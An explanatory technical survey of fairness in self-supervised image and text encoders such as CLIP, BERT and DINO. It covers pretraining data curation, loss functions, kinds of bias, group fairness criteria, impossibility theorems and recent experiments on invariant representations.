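# Fairness of self-supervised vision and language representations, and the role of pretraining data curation

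## Encoders, pretraining data and the meanings of fairness

An encoder is a neural network that turns an image or a piece of text into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Other programs use this vector, called a representation or an embedding, as input in place of the raw pixels or words. An encoder is self-supervised if its training targets come from the data themselves, such as a second crop of the same photograph, a hidden word in a sentence, or the caption beside a picture on a website. Because nobody has to label the data, developers can train on hundreds of millions of web images or billions of words. These data also reflect how people photograph and describe men and women, the old and the young, and people of different races and regions, and an encoder can learn those patterns. The fairness questions are what information about these groups the vectors contain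 and whether it makes the systems built on them treat people unequally.

### One encoder, many systems

Training an encoder takes far more computation than adapting one that is already trained. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, OpenAI's widely used pair of encoders for images and text. The paper's largest vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches, took twelve days to train on 256 graphics processors. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), which introduced Google's text encoder of that name, reported that anyone starting from the pretrained model could replicate its results in at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU, Google's AI chip.

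Developers therefore tend to download an encoder. For text, *mmBERT* (2025) describes encoders as still the predominant choice for classification and retrieval where speed matters. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) trained encoders and text-generating models on the same data with the same recipe, and found encoders better at both tasks. For vision, *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) shows that one image encoder from Meta can be used for classification, object detection and segmentation without changing its weights. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) notes that most language models that accept images also start from a pretrained encoder, often CLIP or its relative SigLIP. Developers can swap one encoder for another, and *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranks dozens of released ones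 by how well they work inside such models. A fault in a popular encoder could in principle affect every product that contains it.

The pretraining data vary as much as the networks. BERT's came from a collection of books and from English Wikipedia, about 3.3 billion words. For CLIP, Radford and colleagues gathered 400 million image-caption pairs by searching for text that contained any of 500,000 queries, and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query. The query list and the cap are both curation, if curation means any selection, filtering, deduplication or rebalancing of pretraining data, and a list drawn mainly from English Wikipedia is a fairly strong form of it, although Radford and colleagues describe the pairs as unfiltered and uncurated. *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images* (Goyal, Duval and colleagues, 2022) used less curation, with a billion randomly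 chosen public Instagram images from outside the European Union. DINOv3 used the most. Siméoni and colleagues started from about 17 billion Instagram images that had already passed the platform's content moderation, grouped them into a hierarchy of clusters, and sampled evenly across the clusters to obtain 1.689 billion.

### Training objectives

Training lowers a number, the loss, by adjusting the network's weights. The main families of encoder differ in what the loss compares.

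Contrastive learning compares examples with one another. In SimCLR, the method of Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, a program takes $N$ images and distorts each one twice at random by cropping, recolouring and blurring, which gives $2N$ views. The encoder $f$ turns a view into a representation $h$, and a small additional network turns $h$ into a vector $z$. For two views $i$ and $j$ of the same image the loss is

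$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and $\tau$, the temperature, controls how sharply the loss distinguishes close vectors from distant ones. The loss falls as the vectors for two views of the same photograph move together and those for the other $2(N-1)$ views move away. After training, the developers discard the small additional network and keep $f$.

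The choice of distortions influences what the encoder retains. Chen and colleagues noticed that crops of one image usually share a colour distribution, so a network could match them by colour alone, and they found random recolouring essential to good representations. No comparable distortion removes the visible signs of a person's gender or age. Two crops of a portrait mostly show the same face, hair and clothes. These features help the network match the crops, and the loss does not penalise encoding them in the vector.

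CLIP replaces the second view with a caption. An image encoder and a text encoder map a batch of $N$ pairs into one shared vector space. With $s_{ij}$ for the cosine between image $i$ and caption $j$, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s_{ij}/\tau)} + \log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s_{ji}/\tau)}\right]$$

The first term measures how well the model picks the right caption for each image in the batch, and the second measures how well it picks the right image for each caption. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs. Some authors, including Siméoni and colleagues, call this kind of training weak supervision because people wrote the captions. The captions matter for fairness because they contain the words people choose to describe one another. If web captions put "doctor" beside men more often than beside women, a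 model can lower its loss by placing photographs of men somewhat closer to that word.

A different approach does away with direct comparisons between images. SwAV, from Caron, Misra and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments*, learns $K$ vectors $c_1, \dots, c_K$ called prototypes, which act roughly as cluster centres. Each view receives a code $q$, a soft assignment to the prototypes, and the network must predict the code of one view from the vector of the other:

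$$L(z_t, z_s) = \ell(z_t, q_s) + \ell(z_s, q_t), \qquad \ell(z, q) = -\sum_k q^{(k)} \log \frac{\exp(z^\top c_k/\tau)}{\sum_{k'} \exp(z^\top c_{k'}/\tau)}$$

A model could meet SwAV's training objective by giving every image the same code. SwAV prevents this by spreading each batch equally over the prototypes. This evens out the clusters, but it doesn't affect the balance of demographic groups unless the clusters happen to follow group lines. Goyal and colleagues used SwAV to train on their billion Instagram images.

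DINO, from Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, trains a student network to match a teacher network with the same architecture. Both turn a view into a probability distribution over $K$ outputs, and the student's weights $\theta_s$ minimise

$$\sum_{x}\sum_{x' \neq x} H(P_t(x), P_s(x')), \qquad H(a, b) = -\sum_k a_k \log b_k$$

where $x$ runs over two large crops of an image and $x'$ over those and several small ones. The teacher has no training of its own. Its weights are a moving average of the student's, $\theta_t \leftarrow \lambda\theta_t + (1-\lambda)\theta_s$, with $\lambda$ rising from 0.996 to 1. Two adjustments to the teacher's outputs, centring and sharpening, prevent both networks from settling on one constant answer. DINOv3 keeps this loss, swaps the centring for SwAV's equal-partition step, and adds a similar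 loss on hidden patches of the image.

For text the usual objective is masked-word prediction. BERT's training program picks 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random. It replaces most of these with a mask symbol, some with a random token, and leaves the rest alone. If $M$ is the set of chosen positions and $\tilde{w}$ the altered text, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{i \in M} \log p(w_i \mid \tilde{w})$$

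If the hidden word is the pronoun in "The doctor said that ___ would be late", a model minimises its average loss by matching its probabilities for "he" and "she" to their frequencies in such sentences. The objective therefore directly favours learning the skew of the corpus. *UltraBERT* (2026) observes that recent text encoders still use the BERT-era masking recipe.

### Ways of using an encoder

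A finished encoder reaches its users by several routes, and only some of them alter the representation.

| Use | What further training changes | Does the representation change? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Nothing | No |
| Linear classifier on frozen features | A new output layer | No |
| Fine-tuning | All or part of the encoder, and an output layer | Yes |
| Connection to a language model | A connector, often the language model, sometimes the encoder | Only if the encoder is trained too |

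CLIP can classify images zero-shot because it maps images and texts into the same space. The user writes a list of labels and puts each into a phrase such as "a photo of a doctor". The text encoder turns the phrases into vectors, and the program chooses the phrase whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image's. The user's list can affect the outcome as much as the encoder does. Radford and colleagues gave CLIP a list that mixed demographic labels with crime-related and non-human ones, and CLIP assigned 35.0% of the faces of children aged three to nine to the crime-related or non-human categories. When they added the label "child", the share fell to 4.3%, although the image vectors were unchanged.

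A linear classifier adds one layer on top of the frozen encoder. It computes $Wh + b$, a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$ for each possible answer, and training on labelled examples sets only $W$ and $b$. When researchers use such a classifier to find out what a representation contains, they call it a linear probe. Probe and zero-shot accuracy can differ widely. On the face dataset FairFace, zero-shot CLIP assigned the right race category to 58.3% of the faces labelled White, while a linear probe on CLIP's features did so for 93.4%. The features therefore contained information about race that the zero-shot label phrases did not extract.

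Fine-tuning continues training the encoder on data for a particular task. Devlin and colleagues updated every parameter of BERT this way. Radford and colleagues preferred to evaluate with linear classifiers because fine-tuning adapts the representation to each dataset and can hide what pretraining failed to learn. The same caution applies to fairness scores. *DINOv2* (2023), the paper on DINOv3's predecessor, used an existing test for harmful labels on photographs of people but kept the encoder frozen, whereas the original protocol trained it. Its scores therefore describe the released encoder, while scores from the original protocol describe an encoder after further training.

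Language models that accept images typically pass the encoder's output through a connector, a small network that translates it into the language model's input format. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL starts from the published SigLIP 2 weights. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the developers continued training that encoder on images of varying resolution, then froze it while they trained the connector on about 67 billion tokens, and then trained all parts together on more than two trillion tokens. The encoder inside Qwen3-VL therefore differs from the public SigLIP 2, and fairness results for one may not hold for the other. Later users may leave Qwen3-VL's encoder unchanged. *Read Before You Use* (2026), for instance, adapts Qwen3-VL to a memory task by adding small trainable matrices to the language model while keeping the vision encoder and connector frozen.

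A few recent models have no separate encoder. Google's Gemma-4 12B and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling-Small feed lightly processed pixels into the language model. Harwath and colleagues varied the text that accompanied an image and found that Gemma's internal vectors for the image hardly changed through the first 12 of its 48 layers. They conclude that the early layers act as an implicit encoder. Auditors can therefore still ask what information these models' representations carry, but they have no separate component to test.

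### Four properties that share the name "bias"

A photograph of a female doctor in a hospital corridor could give critics at least four reasons to call an encoder biased, and each reason requires its own measurement.

Demographic encoding is the degree to which a group attribute can be predicted from the representation. If a linear probe can reliably predict from an image's vector whether the person pictured is a woman, the encoder encodes gender. This need not harm the people pictured. A search for "female surgeon" depends on it, and Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *CLIP the Bias* that a model that does not encode gender might be unable to tell "mother" from "father" in a caption.

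Association bias is a systematic link between a group and an unrelated concept. An encoder has this bias if it places photographs of women further from "doctor" than comparable photographs of men. Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on official portraits of members of the US Congress, and it identified every member's gender correctly. But when it chose from a long list of general labels, it attached "doctor" and "executive" more often to the men, and labels about hair more often to the women. An encoder could recognise gender without this bias if its vector for a photograph of a woman encoded her gender but lay as close to "doctor" as the vector for a comparable photograph of a man.

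An accuracy gap is a difference between groups in the accuracy or error rates of a system that performs a task, such as deciding whether the person in a photograph is a doctor. Bias amplification occurs when the association in a model's outputs is stronger than in its training data. A numerical example shows how both differ from association bias. Suppose three classifiers use the same encoder, whose vectors reveal gender, and each labels photographs of 100 men and 100 women, with the same shares of doctors as in its training data.

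| Classifier | Actual doctors, men / women | Labelled "doctor", men / women | Accuracy, men / women | Female doctors recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 90% / 70% | 35 of 50 |
| B | 60 / 30 | 60 / 30 | 100% / 100% | 30 of 30 |
| C | 60 / 30 | 70 / 20 | 90% / 90% | 20 of 30 |

Classifier A labels men and women "doctor" equally often, but it misses 15 of the 50 female doctors and wrongly labels 15 other women, so it has an accuracy gap without an association between gender and occupation. Classifier B makes no mistakes and reproduces the skew of its data exactly, so it has the association without an accuracy gap or amplification. Classifier C amplifies the skew, widening a gender difference of 30 percentage points in the data to 50 points in its outputs. It recognises every male doctor but misses a third of the female doctors, which a check of overall accuracy would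 not reveal because that is the same for both sexes.

### Group fairness criteria

Statistical criteria make these comparisons exact. Let $a$ be the group, $y$ the true label and $\hat{y}$ the system's output, where 1 means "doctor" and 0 means anything else.

Demographic parity holds when the system gives the label at the same rate in both groups, whatever the truth:

$$P(\hat{y}=1 \mid a=0) = P(\hat{y}=1 \mid a=1)$$

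Equalized odds compares people who share a true label. Doctors must have the same chance of recognition in both groups, and non-doctors the same chance of a false "doctor" label:

$$P(\hat{y}=1 \mid a=0, y) = P(\hat{y}=1 \mid a=1, y) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1$$

Worst-group accuracy drops the comparison and reports the accuracy of the subgroup with the poorest result:

$$\min_{g} P(\hat{y}=y \mid g)$$

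The subgroups $g$ are often combinations of group and true label, such as female doctors or male non-doctors.

Classifier A meets demographic parity but fails equalized odds, because it recognises 90% of male doctors and only 70% of female doctors. Classifier B meets equalized odds but fails demographic parity. Classifier C fails both, and its worst-group accuracy is 67%, for female doctors. Whenever the groups differ in their share of doctors, a classifier that makes no errors must violate demographic parity, so the conflict between A and B is not specific to these numbers. Choosing a criterion means deciding whether the system should reproduce such a difference, which cannot be settled by measurement.

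Alabdulmohsin and colleagues turn demographic parity into a measure of association bias. For groups $k$, labels $r$ and a model that gives image $x$ the score $f_r(x)$ for label $r$, they take the largest gap:

$$\max_{k,r}\left|\,\mathbb{E}[f_r(x) \mid s_k=1] - \mathbb{E}[f_r(x) \mid s_k=0]\,\right|$$

where $s_k$ indicates membership of group $k$. With the true labels $y_r$ in place of the model's scores, the same expression measures association bias in a dataset, and amplification is the amount by which the model's value exceeds the data's (0.5 against 0.3 for classifier C). They keep this apart from a simpler imbalance, the distance between a group's share of the data and some target share. If 80% of the images show only men and the target is half, that imbalance is large even if no occupation goes with either gender.

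These criteria were designed for systems with a fixed list of outputs. CLIP accepts any label a user types, and Alabdulmohsin and colleagues warn that the usual definitions do not extend easily to such systems and may give contradictory results under different set-ups. A system with a good score can also still cause harm once deployed. Radford and colleagues give the example of a company that cites high accuracy on underrepresented groups to justify facial recognition, then uses it in ways that disproportionately harm some of those groups.

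### Perceived and self-identified groups

Each of these measurements requires group labels, and most datasets record only how a person looked to an annotator. FairFace sorts faces into two genders and seven races. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues treat the gender labels in three common test sets, FairFace, UTKFace and MIAP, as perceived gender, and they had to infer perceived gender in their training data from the images and captions. Casual Conversations, a collection of videos of paid participants, is a partial exception. Goyal and colleagues report that its participants stated their own age and gender, while annotators assigned skin tone. *DINOv2* describes all three labels as self-reported, which conflicts with that account on skin tone, so its skin-tone results are better read as results by annotated appearance.

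When a probe predicts perceived gender with 97% accuracy, that figure measures its agreement with annotators who judged the same images, not with how the people pictured identify. High agreement is hardly surprising, since both judgements rest on the same visible cues. People whom annotators misjudge are counted in the wrong group in every accuracy gap. FairFace has no category for non-binary people, and Radford and colleagues, who used its categories to allow comparison with earlier work, add that the dataset lacks entire demographic groups. An encoder could perform badly for all these people without any effect on its score.

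## Theory: what a fair representation can guarantee

Because many systems can share one encoder, some researchers have tried to make its representation fair, so that the developers of those systems do not each have to address fairness themselves. If the vectors carry no information about a person's group, a classifier that uses only the vectors will make each decision at the same rate in every group, which is demographic parity. Equalized odds requires a different condition, which depends on the task, and both conditions have drawbacks when an outcome is more common in one group than in another.

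### What independence implies

Let $X$ be an image or a text, $A$ the person's group, and $Z = g(X)$ the representation that an encoder $g$ produces. A classifier $h$ sees only $Z$ and outputs $\hat{Y} = h(Z)$. The representation is independent of the group, written $Z \perp A$, if every vector is equally likely in both groups:

$$P(Z=z \mid A=0) = P(Z=z \mid A=1) \quad \text{for every } z$$

The classifier flags some vectors (those with $h(z)=1$) and not others. The share of a group that it flags is the total probability of the flagged vectors in that group:

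$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) = \sum_{z:\,h(z)=1} P(Z=z \mid A=a)$$

Every term in the sum is the same for both groups, so the totals are equal, which is demographic parity. For continuous vectors, an integral replaces the sum. The proof assumes nothing about $h$ or its prediction target, so it covers every classifier and every task, provided that the population stays the same and the classifier receives no other information about the person.

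For equalized odds, the matching condition is independence within each true label $Y$, written $Z \perp A \mid Y$. If $Y$ means "is a doctor", each vector must be equally likely for male and female doctors, and equally likely for men and women who are not doctors. Applying the same sum to doctors and non-doctors separately shows that the classifier recognises equal shares of male and female doctors, and wrongly labels equal shares of the other men and women as doctors.

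This guarantee holds only for the label that the developer conditioned on. Suppose that the label $Y$ is whether a person is a doctor, and that the representation $Z$ is a single bit recording this. Then $Z \perp A \mid Y$ holds because $Y$ determines $Z$. Suppose that a user wants to recognise hospital employees instead. If 60% of the male employees and 30% of the female employees are doctors, a classifier that flags the doctors will find 60% of the men and 30% of the women, which violates equalized odds for the new task. The developer of a general-purpose encoder therefore cannot promise equalized odds for tasks that were not specified in advance.

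Neither implication works in reverse. Classifier B in the earlier doctor example used vectors that revealed gender and still met equalized odds. If a representation encodes group membership, someone could build an unfair classifier on it, such as one that outputs the group. A particular classifier built on it can still be fair.

### The case for transferable fair representations

One reason to make the representation itself fair is that the data owner may not control how others use it. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) describes a data owner who sells representations to a vendor, who trains classifiers on them. The vendor may be indifferent to fairness or may want to discriminate. If the owner removes the group information before the sale, they do not have to trust the vendor or inspect its models.

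Their method, LAFTR, trains an encoder together with an adversary, a network that tries to predict $A$ from $Z$. The encoder learns to make the adversary fail while it keeps enough information to predict a label or reconstruct the input. They score the adversary by

$$L = P(\text{correct} \mid A=0) + P(\text{correct} \mid A=1) - 1$$

which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Madras and colleagues prove that no classifier on $Z$ can have a parity gap larger than the score of the best possible adversary. The proof turns the classifier into an adversary. Say a classifier flags 40% of men and 20% of women. An adversary that guesses "man" for everyone flagged and "woman" for everyone else is right about 40% of the men and 80% of the women, so it scores $0.4 + 0.8 - 1 = 0.2$, exactly the parity gap. The best adversary scores at least as much. A similar bound covers equalized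 odds, but there the adversary also sees the true label, and the bound applies to that label only.

The bound makes approximate independence useful. If the best possible adversary correctly identifies 55% of each group, no classifier using the representation can have a parity gap above 10 percentage points. A weaker adversary gives no such guarantee, because its accuracy underestimates how unfair a later classifier could be.

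Madras and colleagues tested transfer on the Heritage Health data, which contain insurance claims and physician records for over 60,000 patients. They trained an encoder to hide whether a patient was above or below 70, conditioning on an index of serious illness. They then froze the encoder and trained ordinary classifiers on its output for ten new tasks, such as predicting whether a patient would file a claim for a particular condition. Their method, LAFTR, had the smallest equalized-odds gap of the five approaches on seven of the ten tasks, with little loss of accuracy. They report that it reduced the gap by about 20% on average relative to a classifier trained directly on the data, although their task-by-task figures average closer to 40%. An alternative that only made the outputs fair on the original task barely improved fairness on the new ones.

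These are good results, but the theorem does not explain them because it does not cover odds gaps for new labels. The encoder also had not removed much of the available information about age group. A separate network predicted the age group from LAFTR's vectors with 76.1% accuracy, compared with 78.7% for a representation trained without fairness constraints and about 74% for always guessing the larger group.

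When a representation is not fully independent of the group, *Deep Fair Learning* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) bounds the disparity of later classifiers by the statistical dependence that remains, as long as those classifiers are not too complex. The experiments replace the classifier but keep the same target, so they do not test new tasks.

Oneto, Donini and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Fair and Transferable Representations*, prove a result for new tasks. They learn a linear representation from $T$ tasks at once and require the average vector to be the same in both groups on each task. If future tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks, the expected mismatch between group averages on a new task exceeds the average training mismatch by an amount that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$. Equal averages are a weaker requirement than independence, because two groups with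 the same average can still differ in how many members exceed a threshold. Users of a public encoder also seem unlikely to choose tasks that resemble a random draw from its developer's training tasks.

### The cost of parity when prevalences differ

Independence protects parity even when parity conflicts with accuracy. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, quantified the conflict. Let $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ be the shares of each group with a positive label, also called prevalences or base rates, and let $e_0$ and $e_1$ be a classifier's error rates in the two groups. Under demographic parity,

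$$e_0 + e_1 \geq |\pi_0 - \pi_1|$$

The derivation needs only counting. Let $r$ be the share of people that the classifier flags, which parity makes equal in both groups. In group $a$, the flagged share differs from the share of true positives only through mistakes: false positives $FP_a$ add to it and false negatives $FN_a$ subtract from it. With both expressed as shares of the whole group,

$$r - \pi_a = FP_a - FN_a, \qquad e_a = FP_a + FN_a$$

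so $|r - \pi_a| \leq e_a$. The distance between the two prevalences cannot exceed the distance from one to $r$ plus the distance from $r$ to the other:

$$|\pi_0 - \pi_1| \leq |\pi_0 - r| + |r - \pi_1| \leq e_0 + e_1$$

In this example, a disease affects 10% of one group and 30% of another, and each group has 100 people. The table shows the fewest errors any classifier can make if it flags both groups at the same rate.

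| Flagged in each group | Errors where prevalence is 10% | Errors where prevalence is 30% | $e_0 + e_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | Misses 20 of 30 ill people | 20% |
| 20% | Wrongly flags 10 of 90 healthy people | Misses 10 of 30 ill people | 20% |
| 30% | Wrongly flags 20 of 90 healthy people | None | 20% |

At a rate of 20%, the best possible classifier misses a third of the ill people in the high-prevalence group and wrongly flags a ninth of the healthy people in the low-prevalence group. It violates equalized odds because it finds every ill person in the low-prevalence group but only two thirds of those in the high-prevalence group. Changing the rate moves errors from one group to the other without reducing their sum.

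The bound comes from parity itself, so it also applies to a classifier that works on raw data. At least one group must have an error rate of half the difference in prevalence or more. The bound does not depend on group size, so a small minority could bear most of the errors while overall accuracy stays high. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) points out that a criterion of equal error rates, unlike parity, would still permit a perfect classifier.

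Allowing a parity gap $\Delta_{DP}$ lowers the minimum sum of the two groups' error rates to $|\pi_0 - \pi_1| - \Delta_{DP}$. Zhao and Gordon tested this on Adult, a dataset from the 1994 US census in which 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women earned at least $50,000. They trained a network to predict income with an adversary of increasing strength. At a moderately high setting, the parity gap fell from 0.189 to 0.032, while overall error rose only from 15.7% to 16.6%. The strongest setting reduced the gap slightly further, to 0.028, but raised overall error to 20.1%. Without any adversary, the summed error rates were already 0.275, well above the minimum of 0.197 for exact parity, so the bound did not force them to rise. A more accurate classifier would have started closer to that minimum.

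Zhao and Gordon also show that representations independent of group membership limit the difference in error rates between groups if the best decision rule is nearly the same in both groups and the labels contain little noise. This guarantee is weaker when the prevalences differ, because then either the best rules differ or the labels are noisy given the vectors, and their upper bound on the difference in error rates is at least $|\pi_0 - \pi_1|$. On Adult, the difference in error rates barely changed, from 0.115 without the adversary to 0.112 at its strongest setting.

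### Unknown populations and unknown tasks

The proof that independence gives parity assumes a fixed population. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proves that without this assumption, no representation can guarantee parity unless it allows only classifiers that give everyone the same answer. Any other classifier must flag some people in one group and leave some in the other unflagged. If a population consists of these two sets of people in equal numbers, the parity gap is 1.

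Such a population is extreme, but milder changes are routine. Lechner and colleagues give the example of university admissions, where applicants differ between programmes and from year to year. A change in group sizes alone would not break the guarantee, because parity compares rates within groups. The guarantee fails if the mix of applicants changes more in one group than in the other.

Lechner and colleagues also prove a stronger result about equalized odds, which holds even if the population never changes. If two tasks differ and at least one has unequal prevalences across groups, no representation can allow perfect accuracy on both and also ensure that every classifier built on it meets equalized odds for both. Suppose the tasks are again to identify doctors and hospital employees. If the representation allows perfect accuracy on both, someone could use it to build a perfect detector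 for each. Because the guarantee covers every classifier, the doctor detector would have to meet equalized odds when used to find hospital employees, and the employee detector would have to meet equalized odds when used to find doctors. They show that both can be true only if doctors are equally common among men and women, and hospital employees are too.

How much the theorem matters depends on whom the developer wants to guard against, because it concerns protection from any user, including a malicious one. An honest user who reached perfect accuracy on either task would meet equalized odds, because a classifier without errors has equal error rates across groups. *Information-Theoretic Bounds on The Removal of Attribute-Specific Bias From Neural Networks* (2023) adds that the parity result rules out a guarantee for all tasks but not for a specific one. *Fair Representation* (2021) argues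 that a representation can guarantee that several group fairness criteria hold approximately, even for unknown tasks. It can guarantee them exactly only when the base rates are equal, and otherwise a fairer representation is less useful for telling positives from negatives.

Lechner and colleagues also show that two features can each be harmless alone but together allow complete discrimination. For example, suppose one number in a vector is a coin toss, and another repeats the toss for men and reverses it for women. Gender can't be predicted from either number alone, but comparing the two reveals it exactly. Auditors who examine an encoder's output one dimension at a time would miss this.

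These theorems describe worst cases. *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) tests five published methods on ordinary new tasks. Each method uses a single training label to decide what information to keep. The paper's benchmark, TransFair, uses two datasets. One holds census records for about 184,000 working Californians, with sex as the group and an income above $50,000 as the training label. The other is the Heritage Health data again, with age divided at 60. Each dataset has four further tasks, ranging from closely related to the training label to almost unrelated to it. Pouget and colleagues trained the representations on the original label only, fitted a small neural network for each task, and measured accuracy and the parity gap.

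All five methods did reasonably well on the closely related tasks and worse on the weakly related ones. On some of the health tasks, classifiers built on the supposedly fair representations had larger parity gaps than classifiers trained on the original data without regard to fairness. The tasks were not too hard, since one of the methods, FARE, balanced accuracy and fairness reasonably well on every task when Pouget and colleagues trained it on that task's own label.

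This does not contradict the parity proof, because exact independence would have given parity on all the tasks. The methods had left some group information in the vectors, and testing on the training label had not revealed it. A representation can also do well on such a test and be useless for anything else. A developer can replace the whole vector with one bit, the predicted label, and lose nothing on the test. Pouget and colleagues therefore tried training the representations to reconstruct the input instead of predicting the label. This helped FARE considerably on weakly related tasks but hurt it on closely related ones, and the gains for two other methods were small.

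### Removing demographic information in practice

In *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of independence, which they call marginal invariance ($Z \perp A$) and class-conditional invariance ($Z \perp A \mid Y$). They used five tabular datasets: Adult, a Dutch census, US communities and their crime rates, Taiwanese credit records, and COMPAS, which records reoffending by criminal defendants. The groups in these datasets were defined by sex, race, or the racial make-up of a community. They also used chest X-rays from CheXpert for two tasks, detecting edema (fluid in the lungs) and detecting cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), with groups defined by recorded sex.

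Parikh and colleagues tested the effect of prevalence using four versions of each tabular dataset: one with natural prevalences, one with equal prevalences, and two with 50% or 75% of the positive examples deleted from the group that already had fewer. For the X-rays, they compared the natural data with a version missing half of the positive images of women. They then trained ordinary classifiers and classifiers with each kind of invariance. They enforced invariance mainly with fair normalizing flows, which estimate the distribution of each group's data and align the resulting representations. The tabular experiments took 1,800 training runs.

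They checked each representation with several probes and measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The table gives parity and equalized-odds gaps for the versions with half the positives deleted.

| Dataset | Ordinary training, parity / odds gap | Marginal invariance, parity / odds gap | Class-conditional invariance, parity / odds gap |
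|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.40 / 0.28 | 0.04 / 0.40 | 0.17 / 0.08 |
| Dutch census | 0.30 / 0.05 | 0.01 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.03 |
| Communities and crime | 0.43 / 0.20 | 0.05 / 0.28 | 0.40 / 0.28 |
| Taiwanese credit | 0.07 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 0.14 | 0.04 / 0.01 |
| COMPAS | 0.21 / 0.15 | 0.02 / 0.11 | 0.10 / 0.04 |
| Edema | 0.15 / 0.10 | 0.01 / 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.02 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.13 / 0.09 | 0.01 / 0.05 | 0.04 / 0.01 |

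Marginal invariance nearly eliminated the parity gap on every dataset, as expected from the proof. On Adult, it cut the parity gap from 0.40 to 0.04. However, it also raised the odds gap from 0.28 to 0.40 and lowered the AUROC for predicting income from 0.89 to 0.79. The odds gap also rose on three of the other four tabular datasets.

The Adult figures come from training data in which the income difference between women and men was deliberately widened, so that 6% of the women and 31% of the men had high incomes, compared with 11% and 31% in the natural version. The figures also depend on the threshold at which the classifier predicts a high income. Parikh and colleagues chose it on validation data to balance the two kinds of error, and it was near 0.2. At the common threshold of 0.5, marginal invariance reduced the odds gap on Adult from 0.39 to 0.06, because the classifier then predicted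 a high income for few people in either group. On the Dutch census, the odds gap rose at both thresholds.

For the X-rays, marginal invariance roughly halved the odds gap and lowered diagnostic AUROC by only 0.01. This is consistent with the theory, because exact marginal invariance keeps the odds gap above zero when prevalences are unequal and the classifier is informative, but ordinary training may leave a larger gap. A medium setting reduced the odds gap further, to 0.02 for edema and 0.01 for cardiomegaly. However, calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and actual frequencies, got worse. At the strongest setting, the edema model overestimated women's risk by about 7 percentage points on average and underestimated men's by about 3, whereas the ordinary model was off by about 1 point or less for both.

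Class-conditional invariance looks better in the table, with small odds gaps on six of the seven tasks and an AUROC loss of at most 0.03. The exception is communities and crime, which has very few test examples in one group. But on the tabular data, the paper's averages conflict with its results for individual training runs. For Adult, the individual runs have odds gaps between 0.41 and 0.48, while the reported average is 0.08. The X-ray results do not have this problem, so they are better evidence for the method.

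Class-conditional invariance can also hold when the population changes. If a disease becomes more common in one group but the group's ill and healthy members each look the same as before, the vectors within each label keep their distributions, so equalized odds still holds. The same shift can break marginal invariance because it changes the group's overall distribution. When Parikh and colleagues trained on equal prevalences and tested on increasingly unequal ones, the parity gap under marginal invariance grew from 0.02 to 0.19, while the odds gap under class-conditional invariance stayed at 0.05 or below.

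Matching groups within a label can still hide real differences between them. If the ill women in a dataset have milder disease than the ill men, the encoder must give both groups the same distribution of vectors, so the same vector will correspond to different severity in a woman and a man. Marginal invariance can also require a model to treat similar patients differently because of their group.

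Most methods did not achieve invariance. Parikh and colleagues first tried a popular adversarial method on the X-rays, with eight adversary strengths and five random seeds, and probes could still identify sex with an AUROC of about 0.95. A smaller comparison covered 51 configurations for edema, with one seed each. In it, LEACE, which removes information that a linear probe could use, left the AUROC for sex at 0.96. A nonlinear extension of LEACE brought linear probes close to chance, but nonlinear probes still reached between 0.83 and 0.91. Some methods hid sex almost completely but often worsened diagnostic performance. With Obliviator, for example, the diagnostic AUROC dropped from 0.84 to about 0.75. Even the flows in the table left sex partly predictable from the X-ray representations, with an AUROC of about 0.6.

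A small fairness gap is poor evidence that a method has removed group information. The adversarial X-ray models had odds gaps of only 0.03 to 0.04, although their representations still revealed patients' sex. Parikh and colleagues suggest that some of the benefits in earlier papers came from a mild regularising effect of methods that did not remove group information.

### Encoding and shortcuts

Encoded group information is still worth worrying about because a model may use it as a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence for the label itself. If edema is more common among men in the training images, a model can lower its loss by raising the score of any X-ray that looks male, but only if it encodes sex. A model that does this will tend to miss edema in women and overdiagnose it in men, and it may fail at a hospital where the prevalences differ.

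Parikh and colleagues accept this argument. They found that ordinary training encoded group membership more strongly than accurate prediction required. In the X-ray models, class-conditional invariance reduced the AUROC for identifying sex among patients with the same diagnosis from 0.98 to about 0.6, with hardly any loss in diagnostic performance. But they disagree with complete removal as a goal, and recommend reducing the encoding to the lowest level that keeps predictions accurate and fair. That level will usually be above zero for a disease that affects one sex more often.

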